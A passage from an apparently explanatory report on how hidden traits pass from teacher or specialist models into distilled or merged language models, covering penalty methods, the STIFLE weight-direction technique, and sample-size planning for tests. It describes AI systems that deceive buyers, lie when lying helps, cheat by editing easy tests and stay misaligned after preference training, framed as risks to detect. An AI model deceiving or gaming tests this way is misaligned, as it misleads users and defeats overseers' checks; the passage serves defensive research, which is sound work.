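| Students | Trait, ordinary SFT | Trait, liminal training | Mathematics, ordinary SFT | Mathematics, liminal training |
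|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five models | +3.3 | +0.9 | +23.0 | +22.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +13.3 | +4.1 | +23.9 | +25.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | +0.9 | +0.3 | +34.8 | +27.5 |

On average, liminal training removed about three quarters of the transfer and lowered mathematics scores by less than a point, although Llama's score fell by more than seven points. The team also tried freezing some of the model's layers, but this removed only part of the trait and reduced the skill further with each additional frozen layer.

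However, the trait figures are averages over all of training, so a method that only delayed the trait would also look good. Kitkana and Arora found such a delay in their small digit-recognition network. The hidden skill passed more slowly at first, then faster as the penalty faded, and final accuracy fell only from 55.3% to 49.0%. A developer who uses liminal training should therefore check the final model, and perhaps keep some of the penalty until the end.

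If the trait is known, a more selective penalty is possible. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* measures how far the student has drifted towards a particular trait, using the probabilities it gives to a fixed set of test answers. Call this drift c. The penalty is

λ · [ max(0, c − high)² + max(0, low − c)² ]

The penalty is zero while c stays between the two limits and grows quickly outside them. In Qwen, it reduced malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4% with no loss of accuracy on the training task. An ordinary KL penalty that achieved the same reduction lowered accuracy by about 12 points. The results were worse for Llama, where accuracy fell by about 4 points in the runs on animal preferences, even though only one of the five preferences had passed strongly to the student without the penalty.

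Both methods add a term to the student's loss, so on-policy distillation could use them too, but these experiments used SFT. A competitive disposition may also be harder to describe with test answers than a favourite animal, especially if it appears only when lying is useful.

### Removing a trait from the finished model

Developers can still try to remove the trait from the finished generalist, however they combined the specialists. They can add an alignment vector, distil from an aligned teacher, or train further on human preferences. In Anthropic's experiment, the model was still misaligned in some contexts after the preference training.

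All of these push the model towards known good behaviour. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, try to find and remove a trait that nobody has identified. Their method, STIFLE, assumes that a teacher's trait changes a student's weights in nearly the same way whatever the task, while the changes from skills vary from task to task. The developer has the teacher generate a dataset for each of several tasks and fine-tunes a separate copy of the starting model on each dataset, which gives one weight change per dataset. STIFLE then searches for directions in which the average change is large compared with the variance across datasets.

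Suppose there are three datasets and the weight changes have only two directions:

| Direction | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Mean | Variance | Mean ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 50 |
| Skill | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6.0 | 10.7 | 0.6 |

The skill dominates the average change, but after division by the variance the result points almost entirely at the trait. In general,

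estimated direction ∝ S⁻¹ · (average weight change)

where S is the table of variances and covariances across the datasets. The developer then subtracts the part of the student's weight change that lies in this direction.

Egan and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B with animal preferences and ten tasks, including number lists, mathematics and news summaries. For each task they estimated the direction from the other nine. Subtracting it removed the preference without harming performance on the task. When they moved the weights much further along the same line, the model mentioned the animal in answers to unrelated questions. Moving the weights that far damaged the model, but it would let a developer discover a trait without knowing what to look for.

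A competitive disposition may break STIFLE's assumptions. The method requires that the trait doesn't help with the tasks, which is true of a love of owls but not of a willingness to mislead buyers. It also requires the trait to be consistent. A specialist that lies only when lying helps it might pass on the habit strongly through sales pitches and hardly at all through mathematics. Egan and colleagues argue that a trait that passes this unevenly is less dangerous. That is true if the trait rarely passes at all, but a habit confined to sales could still do harm whenever the generalist sells something. The method fits off-policy distillation best, since it needs several datasets from the same teacher.

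### Testing a generalist with and without the specialist

Whichever remedy the developer chooses, the generalist needs its own test. The developer builds two versions with the same data, settings and other specialists. One includes the competitive specialist, and the other leaves it out or, better, replaces it with an equally able specialist trained without opponents, so that the two versions are similar in skill. Merging a second time takes little compute, but distillation needs a second training run.

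The tasks should differ from the training games. If the specialist learned from poker and sales pitches, the model could negotiate a delivery date while the other side asks about a delay the model knows of. To test honesty, the model could report on an analysis that failed. To test for cheating, it could solve a coding problem with tests that are easy to edit. Each task needs a version that mentions a rival or a score and a version that doesn't, because a conditional habit might appear in only one.

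Suppose the version without the competitive specialist deceives or cheats in 10% of episodes, and the tester wants to detect a rise to 15%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of episodes for each version is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 · (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 682

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. With only 100 episodes each, the standard error of the difference would be 4.7 points, so a rise of 5 points would be hard to tell from chance. Rare behaviour takes far more testing:

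| Rate without the specialist | Rate with it | Episodes per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 10% | 15% | about 680 |
| 1% | 1.5% | about 7,700 |

Testing negotiation, honesty and cheating separately creates three chances of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% risk across the three tests raises the requirement to about 910 episodes per version for each kind of task.

The calculation assumes that every episode is independent, but testers usually run the same scenario many times. Gisler and colleagues had this problem with 50 questions and 200 answers to each. They computed the difference between two models on each question separately, then used the spread of those 50 differences to judge the average. The same approach works here. Say each version plays every scenario 20 times. Chance alone then gives the differences a standard deviation of about 10 points, and if the specialist's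 real effect also varies by 6 points between scenarios, the total is about 12. Detecting an average rise of 5 points takes

(2.8 · 12 / 5)² ≈ 45 scenarios

or 900 episodes per version.

Results varied widely between Dang and colleagues' three training runs, so a difference between two generalists might come from luck in a single run. Running more episodes with the same two models wouldn't rule this out. The developer should train several pairs and check whether the version with the competitive specialist behaves worse in most of them. If full-size runs are too expensive, the developer could train several pairs of smaller models, then one full-size pair to check that the result still holds.
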